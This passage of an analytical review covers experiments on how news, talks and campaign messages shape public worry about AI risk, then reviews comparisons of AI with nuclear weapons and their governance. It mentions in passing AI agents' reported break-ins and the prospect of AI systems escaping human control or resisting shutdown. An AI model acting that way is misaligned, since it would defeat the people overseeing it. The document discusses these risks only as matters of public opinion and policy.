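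The fourth group makes it possible to test whether the two factors change each other's effects. If people mainly fear losing control, superiority should worry them most when nobody can overrule the AI, since a brilliant machine that nobody can stop is more dangerous than a mediocre one. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) reports simulations of conflict between groups that varied realistic and symbolic threats independently. Symbolic threats could drive hostility when material danger was low, but they became secondary once the simulated characters perceived a realistic threat. If people reacted to AI in the same way, superiority would instead bother them most when engineers could still overrule it. Because the characters were simulated, this result is a reason to test the idea on people rather than evidence about how people react. Detecting such an interaction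 takes twice as many people per group as detecting a simple difference of the same size, or about 400 per group for an interaction of 0.28.

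## Experiments that change what people read or hear about AI risk

A few headlines, an article or a talk can make people more alarmed about AI, usually by a modest amount. These messages resemble real news more than the stories about Corion or the films of robots did, but their effects are harder to trace to a single cause because a realistic warning mixes several threats. Researchers have also measured nearly all the changes within minutes of people seeing or hearing the message. Campaigners who want stricter AI laws disagree about whether to warn people about extinction or about jobs and children.

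### Do extinction headlines distract from everyday harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that the warnings distract from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the distraction hypothesis. They tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people, after publicly registering their hypotheses.

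Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

Study 1 surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 surveyed 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK in May, and Study 3 surveyed 4,800 Americans in June. Participants rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings.

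| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
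| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. The researchers tested 69 hypotheses, so even if the headlines had no effect, we would expect about 3 significant results by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3). The adjusted values correct for this.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm. The change was small, about 6% of the length of the five-point scale in Study 3, and on the ten-point scale it could have been chance. The capability question was also ambiguous, because people were asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't might give either a high or a low rating. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem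 after Study 1, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

If existential headlines were a distraction, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. But six of the seven estimates are positive. The exception is the drop in perceived impact in Study 2, which just missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger Study 3. Weighting the two results by sample size gives

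(−0.42 × 3,000 + 0.11 × 4,800) / 7,800 ≈ −0.09,

or less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale.

Participants in Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They also thought existential harm would matter about as much as immediate harm if it happened. That answer is hard to take literally, as is the German respondents' mild rating of an AI that destroys humanity.

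These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation. But distraction could also happen in newsrooms and government offices. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the dispute as partly about whether existential risk draws resources away from current harms. If a newspaper's only AI reporter covers an event about extinction risk instead of one about current harms, a survey of the paper's readers wouldn't detect the missing story.

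### Articles about benefits and risks

Researchers in the US tested longer messages in May 2024, using mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article predicted that AI would improve healthcare, jobs, public safety and education. The other covered the same topics pessimistically, warning for example that students might no longer learn to write. The benefit article had 829 readers and the risk article had 877. A control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The table gives the differences from the control group in points on seven-point scales.

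| What participants rated | Benefit article | Risk article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's future effects on jobs, health, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | None detected | +0.21 |
| Belief that science can overcome almost any problem | None detected | −0.22 |
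| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | None detected | +0.31 |

(The paper gives identical figures for the second and third rows, which may be a copying error.)

These changes are larger than those the headlines produced. In an earlier experiment, a single-sentence message had very little effect. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message and 55% among those who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A full article gives readers specific reasons to worry, which may matter more than how terrible the outcome is.

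The risk article changed views of AI's effects twice as much as the benefit article did. Outside an experiment, people hear about both risks and benefits, and they may pay less attention to a warning if they have just read about a new cancer treatment. No participant read both articles, so the results can't show which would have more influence on someone who did.

The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so impatient people were not removed from it. If the three groups started out equally large, the article groups lost about a third of their members, and those who remained may have been more interested in AI or more cooperative. Comparing the two article groups with each other is safer because they lost similar numbers. Their ratings of AI's future effects differed by 1.2 points.

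### Human-like wording and a packet of warnings

Writers often describe AI in human terms, saying that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides". If AI alarms people because it seems too human, such language might alarm them more. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the language's effects on 815 Americans between January and May 2026.

Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers edited each text into two versions, one describing the AI in human-like terms and one in plainer terms. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer one replaced this with "the mechanisms behind them". Participants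 answered questions about AI before and after reading.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the results are ten times as likely if the text changed people's views as if it didn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can also provide evidence that a text made no meaningful difference.

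When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of 13 outcomes, including worry about losing control of AI. The result for the other outcome, how good AI would be at teaching, was inconclusive. So calling a program's output a "decision" apparently doesn't frighten people much, which is some evidence against a broad version of the status explanation. However, the researchers didn't ask about human uniqueness or worth, and we can't infer from a single reading what years of hearing about machines that think might do.

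A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One article said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the group took a much more negative view of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and was less confident that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor of about 37).

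The results for loss of control were inconclusive. Participants rated, for example, whether humans might no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI, and their answers were about equally consistent with a real change and with no change. This is disappointing, because a packet about catastrophe is the sort of text that should increase fear of losing control. The Bayes factor for social impact shows that the warnings worked, but not which of the dangers in them was responsible.

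The design made a change in this fear hard to detect. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked about loss of control with different sets of statements before and after the reading, and every participant got the two sets in the same order. If the second set was harder to agree with, it could have hidden an increase in worry. The questions about safety testing had the same problem, so part of the apparent loss of confidence in testing might come from the change in questions rather than the packet. The result for social impact is more reliable because it is based on a single question.

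After reading the warnings, participants also described a chatbot in slightly more human-like terms. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and elsewhere they call a factor of 2.9 weak. If the change is real, frightening people about AI may make it seem more human, whereas the status explanation assumes the opposite causal direction.

### Dates and personal stories

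Warnings about advanced AI can seem remote, so campaigners might try to make the danger seem more imminent. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment on this by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI that could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in a given year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth group got no date.

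Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs. The researchers suggest that participants found it more credible than claims of imminent disruption. None of the forecasts much changed when people expected job losses or how much they supported policies such as retraining workers or a universal basic income.

It would be a mistake to conclude that distant dates frighten people more than near ones. One forecast can be just above the threshold for statistical significance and another just below it, even if their effects are almost the same. With four equal groups of 610, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about

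√(15.7 / 610) ≈ 0.16

standard deviations, so a near date probably has at most a small effect on worry about jobs. (An earlier experiment found that people saw more risk in AI when its effects were due soon, so the question isn't settled.) A date alone also doesn't tell a nurse what AI would do in her hospital.

In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants told an AI system about their lives, and it wrote the opening of a story in which they suffered some misfortune. They then continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases. The topics were cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites (894 people), so the results bear on AI risk only by analogy.

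The researchers compared this with reading an expert-written story on the same topic and with using the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. They measured how close the risk felt to participants' own lives and how much participants supported policies to address it. The differences below are in standard deviations.

| Topic | Closeness, compared with expert story | Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | Policy support, compared with expert story | Policy support, compared with unrelated writing |
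|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10* |
| Satellite attack | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but only the satellite story reliably increased policy support. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. But the two studies also asked different policy questions, and the researchers didn't vary how firm people's opinions were.

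By October 2026, AI was constantly in the news, so opinions about it may be closer to those about science funding. Some questions, such as who should be able to shut down a powerful model, are probably still new to most people, and a personal story might influence opinions on those more, but it would have to be believable. Of 78 substantive complaints about the satellite exercise, 29 were that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about AI taking over the world would presumably attract more such complaints.

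### The Harvard event

At a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI might cause human extinction. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions.

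Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. Audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded, so their answers were not forecasts of what would happen if governments intervened.

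The rise in the median overstates the change. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range as its value. If the 89 people who answered both times are ranked from lowest to highest answer, the median is the 45th person's answer, so a few people moving up a range can raise it by 20 points. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants didn't change their answer.

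Those who did change mostly moved up (29 people, compared with 6 who moved down). If they had just been wavering at random, there should have been about as many falls as rises. The rises were concentrated among people who said they had known little about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
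| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

It makes sense that newcomers changed their views most, since experts had presumably heard the arguments before. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found only a slight and inconclusive increase in concern when AI experts read articles about AI safety. But the Harvard survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people whom Soares had just shaken might have decided that they had known very little beforehand.

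Self-selection limits how far the result applies to other people. Everyone at the event had chosen to spend an evening on a book about human extinction, and their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 YouGov poll. People who would never attend such a talk might be harder to persuade, or they might be easier because more of them would be newcomers.

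Without a control group, it is also unclear whether the talk caused the change even among those who attended. Outside news is an unlikely explanation because the event lasted about an hour. But people may have revised their estimates because they had more time to think about the question, or felt they should give a higher number after listening to Soares. A control group could have answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject.

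Dropout may also have inflated the average. About 180 people attended, 129 answered the first survey, and 40 of those didn't answer the second. Perhaps some of them left because they were unconvinced. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be

6.4 × 89 / 129 ≈ 4.4 points.

### Demand effects and how long a shift lasts

People in a study sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The risk is greater when the same people answer a question before and after reading pages of warnings, as the Doomsday group did. Still, the group didn't give more alarmed answers to every question. Their expectations of AI replacing human work seem to have barely changed, so they were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, unless they thought the researchers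 cared only about some of the questions.

Comparing two messages that push in the same direction reduces the problem of demand effects. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments, people who read the expert story could guess the purpose as easily as people who wrote their own, so a demand effect should have influenced both groups. Pollsters can also word their questions carefully. One team asking about a pause in AI research said that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter, because mentioning more than 1,000 signatures might have pressed respondents to agree.

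These experiments are also hard to interpret because many people have no fixed estimate of the risk. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, noted that the public's median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was 1% in one older survey and 15% in another, depending on how the question was framed. If wording can make that much difference, a talk that raises estimates by a few points may just have reminded people of reasons to choose a higher number, rather than changed a deeply held belief.

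The headline, article and packet experiments, the Harvard survey, and Ashkinaze and colleagues all measured views in the same session, so they can't show whether a shift lasts. Researchers would have to contact participants again weeks later to find out. The flat trend in Pew's polls since 2023, despite an enormous number of AI stories, suggests that many individual shifts fade or cancel out. However, Hou and colleagues point out that language with no detectable effect in one sitting could still matter if people encountered it for years.

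### From worry to policy support

Messages that make people more negative about AI don't always make them want new laws. The risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21. Most Americans already wanted regulation, so fewer people were left to convince. Menon and Zhang found no meaningful change in policy preferences, even though the dates, taken together, modestly increased concern about unemployment.

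The difference between these experiments may come from what the messages presented as the cause of harm. An article that describes surveillance and dangerous errors suggests things that a regulator could forbid. A forecast that AI will replace workers by 2030 might seem to describe something no one can prevent, and someone who believes it may start retraining instead of writing to a senator.

Research on other dangers supports the idea that people need to know what to do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on chatbots and health information, cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) of 127 papers on messages that use fear. These messages generally worked, and they worked better when they explained how to respond. Explaining how to respond is easier for smoking than for AI, because a smoker can quit but no individual can shut down a company's data centre.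 A warning about AI would therefore have to offer political action that people think could succeed.

### Extinction or everyday harms?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners who want strong AI laws should talk about harms people can relate to, especially to jobs and children, and mostly stop trying to mobilise the public with warnings of extinction. Like the people they are arguing with, they take existential risk seriously. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, so they have experience of campaigning and a professional interest in the answer.

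Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and participants picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

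Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and was among the bottom two themes for most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Older people responded especially strongly to messages about jobs and children.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They also cite Google data showing that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 alongside news about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They acknowledge that search data are limited evidence and that nobody has tested their psychological explanations directly on messages about AI.

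The success of the jobs theme may reflect worries about more than money. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, participants often talked about respect and being replaceable, which suggests that they also felt a threat to their worth. Some politically active city dwellers with office jobs, a group the foundation considers easy to mobilise, also saw AI as part of a wider loss of control, meaning control over their lives and the economy rather than over a runaway machine.

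The strongest objections to Trippenbach and colleagues concern their method. Participants picked the best and worst of four messages, which shows how the messages rank but not how much they differ in effectiveness. If a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 10, the extinction message could come last in every comparison and still be nearly as effective. Participants also predicted their own behaviour, and the researchers did not check whether they signed anything. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can lower the theme's average, as happened with mental health.

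Studies that measured changes in belief also found little sign that people reject talk of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe after reading a few headlines, and newcomers at Harvard mostly raised their estimates or left them unchanged. If reminders of death generally made people defensive, at least some of these shifts should have been toward less concern. But Trippenbach and colleagues are mainly concerned with action, and it is easier to believe in a danger than to act on it.

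Reports from campaigners are mixed. One organiser who spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, had expected people to join for other reasons and come to worry about extinction later. Recruiting them was harder than expected. When the administrators of a Facebook group with 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded, and the organiser now wants extinction at the centre of every protest. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a canvasser for politicians who favour AI safety reports that voters were much more willing to discuss existential risk than they had been about six months earlier. Both accounts come from people committed to the cause, but unlike the message test, they describe what happened when campaigners asked for support.

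Other recent evidence favours the economic message. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, polling by Blue Rose Research found that AI had become a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, and that voters saw it as a risk to the economy. This suggests that a campaign about jobs would start with an audience that already cares, whereas in Jain's poll nearly all the voters who expected extinction left AI off their list of top issues. The Blue Rose polling doesn't show that talk of jobs made AI a bigger issue.

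The two sides also disagree about what would happen after a campaign succeeded. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could later help against catastrophic risks. They recognise that the anger might produce only age limits or content warnings. People who favour talking openly about extinction consider this a serious danger, because a government could pass such a law, tell voters it had dealt with AI, and leave companies free to build systems that nobody could shut down.

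## How public speakers and scholars compare AI to nuclear weapons

Researchers, company leaders and politicians who warn about advanced AI often compare it to nuclear weapons, which rank among the most dreaded hazards. Some mean only that AI could do as much damage. Others mean that governments could control it similarly, with inspections and treaties. Critics object more strongly to the second claim, because AI is harder to detect than uranium and private companies build most of it. The comparison also addresses only danger and leaves out unease about human status, which nuclear weapons don't threaten.

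### From the 2023 statement to the US-China talks

In May 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes several comparisons that went further. Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an agency like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants.

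The IAEA looks for governments that might be building bombs in secret, while the Commission makes sure companies run their reactors safely. A proposal to copy the Commission therefore compares AI to nuclear power more than to nuclear weapons.

OpenAI also suggested an international body like the IAEA. Stewart (2023) objected within weeks in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*. In an article for CIRSD, a think tank, Backovsky and Bryson write that Altman joined AI experts such as Gary Marcus and Rumman Chowdhury in promoting the idea, while several nuclear specialists advised against it.

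In 2025, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb and later regretted its consequences. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Hassabis didn't explicitly accept the comparison, but he called for an international institution to govern AI and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example.

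Several public figures returned to the comparison in September 2026, after news of the break-ins by AI agents. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, told Fox News that people know how to control nuclear weapons but don't yet know how to control AI (NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Explains Why AI Is Bigger Threat Than Nukes* (2026)). When CBS News asked Senator Bernie Sanders whether he equated the two, he said the potential danger of AI was "probably greater" (Gulf News' *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons*). He and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and direct the US to seek international agreements against it. Musk pointed to his 2014 post saying that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons (Denver7's *AI industry leaders warn of existential threat*).

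Two other speakers came close to comparing AI to nuclear weapons, but neither mentioned the weapons in the remarks reported by the outlets cited here. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that rival countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology" (The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for verification systems and international reporting of serious incidents, both familiar from arms control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). At the same meeting, the US opposed any global regulator.

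In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence, including a direct channel for either country to warn the other of a serious incident. He didn't compare AI to nuclear weapons in the remarks quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but commentators did. Robert Rubin, a former Treasury Secretary, had urged the two countries in October to learn from Cold War arms control. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees a closer precedent in the confidence-building measures that Cold War rivals used. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers to compare AI to a pathogen, which seems a better match for something that can spread without anyone aiming it.

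These examples show that prominent people make the comparison, but not how common it is in news coverage. To find that out, researchers would have to count how many articles in a large sample of AI coverage mention nuclear weapons.

### Five claims behind the comparison

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons may be making any of five claims, and accepting one doesn't commit anyone to the others.

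| What the speaker claims | Who has made or raised the claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do as much harm as nuclear war, or more | Signatories of the 2023 statement, Musk, Sanders | How the harm would happen |
| Competition to build AI is a dangerous arms race | Coxon | Whether the competitors are building weapons |
| The same technology has peaceful and destructive uses | Klyman and Piliero | Whether anyone can separate those uses |
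| Scientists who build dangerous technology have a duty to warn people | Hassabis's interviewer, Samuel Jay | Whether the warnings are correct |
| Inspections and treaties can limit the danger | Guterres, Hassabis, Rubin | Whether inspectors could find dangerous AI |

The 2023 statement compares AI to nuclear weapons only in the harm it could cause. It also lists pandemics, which have little in common with nuclear weapons except that both could kill enormous numbers of people. Other differences between AI and a bomb therefore don't refute the statement, although they may refute conclusions that other people draw from it.

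Coxon and Sanders use nuclear weapons partly as a contrast to AI. A bomb, however destructive, has no plans of its own and doesn't resist its owners. Both men consider AI more dangerous because people might lose control of it, which is the simplest version of the control explanation of public alarm.

Scholars mostly reject calling competition over AI as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses, but they accept that countries could race to build military AI. An AI race could be harder to stop than the nuclear one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that China has deterred the US with about 600 nuclear warheads, 16% of the US's 3,700. Once a country can destroy its enemy's cities in retaliation, more warheads add little. Political leaders seem to think that there is no similar point at which a country has enough AI, and that falling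 behind would mean losing completely.

The idea that scientists are responsible for how people use their discoveries has a long history. Physicists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945 because they felt that responsibility. Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at MSU Denver, told Denver7 that today's warnings about AI are a lot like those from New Mexico before the US dropped the bomb. But the public heard no such warnings at the time, because the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, was secret. Some people also suspect that AI warnings are marketing, a doubt that wouldn't have applied to the project's physicists because they weren't selling a product.

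### What scholars learn from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their references for more. She included works that focused on AI risk or governance and explicitly used the nuclear case, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War rivalry. She excluded works that didn't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth or made no recommendations.

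This selection makes sense for collecting lessons, but it favours authors who expected to find some. Hatz mentions strong criticism of an IAEA for AI in magazines and newspapers, which her review didn't set out to cover. The 43 works she reviewed therefore can't show what share of experts find the comparison useful.

The works fall into four groups. One group examines the 1930s and 1940s, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible but nobody had yet worked out how to control one. Grace found that Leó Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success in persuading other physicists to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. Ord pointed out that Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project, and concluded that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research until they are about to build a powerful system, because rivals may steal the lead they are counting on.

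Several of these historical works discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the US proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the shock of the atomic bomb briefly made such radical ideas politically possible. The plan failed, which Boudreaux and colleagues blame on Soviet suspicion that it would lock in American dominance. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times expressed a similar suspicion about AI in October 2026. *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* took Rubin's comparison seriously but warned that "arms control" could become a way to make existing technological inequalities permanent.

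Security scholars borrow from theories of deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which countries avoid nuclear war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. In the AI version, each country does not try to dominate the world with superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. Stafford and colleagues combine models of arms races and patent competition. They find that investment in safety can increase the total risk, because a developer that makes its system somewhat safer may feel able to release it much earlier.

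The remaining works deal with international institutions and domestic safety rules. Most that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits. Authors who draw on nuclear power are more optimistic, and some recommend that AI developers, like reactor operators, should have to show that certain risks are below agreed levels before they go ahead.

How well nuclear history supports these lessons varies a great deal. There has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it without the treaties to see what would have happened. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The chance of getting through all 77 years without one would be

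0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46.

Even at a level of risk most people would find appalling, the world would have had nearly an even chance of getting through the whole period without a nuclear war. So the absence of one is weak evidence that the treaties made the world safe.

Ord's warning about secrecy has better support, because it needs only one example and the differences between the technologies strengthen it. If spies could get secrets out of a guarded wartime laboratory, a private company will probably struggle to protect files that someone can copy in minutes. It is much riskier to conclude that inspections will work for AI because they worked for uranium, since the two would have to be similar in the ways that critics dispute.

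Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. Scholars can borrow precise terms such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, and find encouragement to consider ambitious proposals. They also learn something when they find that a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history. But if similarities and differences both make the comparison useful to scholars, its usefulness isn't evidence that AI can be governed like nuclear weapons.

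### Could AI be as dangerous as nuclear weapons?

The case for nuclear-style control of AI depends on four premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.
2. Treaties and inspections have made nuclear weapons less dangerous.
3. Inspectors could find and measure what makes AI dangerous, as they do with nuclear material.
4. Governments could make AI developers accept limits, and would be willing to do so.

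If all four premises are true, governments have a good reason to negotiate treaties and inspections for AI. The premise about treaties is plausible, but one nuclear age isn't enough evidence to confirm it.

The main objection to the premise about catastrophe is that nobody knows how one would happen. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* lists this among Stewart's reasons for doubting the comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a roundtable in Washington in February 2026 likewise called the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons certain and fairly well understood, and those of AI uncertain. Over 60 people took part in the event, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, co-organised and helped to fund.

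Defenders can reply that Szilárd also warned about a weapon that didn't exist. He was right to worry, and proof would not have come until a bomb had been built and exploded. However, physicists already had a good theory of how a bomb would work, and there is no comparable theory of how an AI would escape human control or what it would do next. Szilárd's example shows that a catastrophe can be worth preparing for before it has ever happened, but it isn't evidence that an AI catastrophe is more likely.

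In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of Stanford University argue that the harm from AI would not be sudden, and that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail far from any explosion. AI could similarly disrupt society through a long chain of effects, and they think it has already begun to do so through disinformation, political polarisation and fake images and videos. They worry that comparing AI to a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

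This objection matters more for what governments would do. It doesn't make AI any less dangerous, since nuclear winter could kill more people than the explosions that caused it. The danger of nuclear weapons was hard to miss in 1945. More than 300 American bombers took part in the firebombing of Tokyo that March, and in August a single plane destroyed Hiroshima. In an essay for the Washington roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and may instead spread gradually, like electricity. If so, a political shock like the one that made the Baruch Plan thinkable might never come. Jay answered "Probably" when a Denver7 reporter asked whether people would need such a moment before they took AI seriously.

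AI also differs from nuclear weapons in what its makers intend. Countries build nuclear weapons to threaten destruction, and normally someone must decide to use one. AI companies are trying to build something useful, but if they lose control of it, it could cause a disaster nobody wanted. Deterrence works by frightening people who have something to lose, and there may be no way to frighten a runaway AI, which is a good objection to treating a superintelligent system as just another enemy armed with missiles.

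The objection that an AI may not feel fear is weaker against agreements that limit what people build. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a scheme that aims the threat of sabotage at governments, so it doesn't matter whether an AI can feel fear. Nuclear history also includes dangers that nobody intended. Panda attributes the Cuban Missile Crisis largely to misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations, and he thinks AI developers should learn from it that technical safeguards aren't enough. Managers also need to listen when engineers find serious flaws.

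### Inspectors, companies and commercial benefits

The premise about inspections is the weakest. Only a few materials can fuel a nuclear weapon, and producing them takes large facilities, so the IAEA can define how much uranium or plutonium is significant and check that none is missing. AI consists of software and data, which inspectors can't weigh. Once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can copy it. Klyman and Piliero point out that removing its safeguards is also cheap and easy.

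Defenders usually reply that inspectors could monitor computer chips instead. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and the US and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI when Klyman and Piliero wrote. A policy brief from the Peace Research Center Prague calls computing power the most tangible part of AI to govern. Baker, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, thinks verification could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear arms if researchers develop the right methods early enough. Some of the IAEA's existing tools, such as open-source analysis and voluntary reports, also don't depend on measuring radioactive material.

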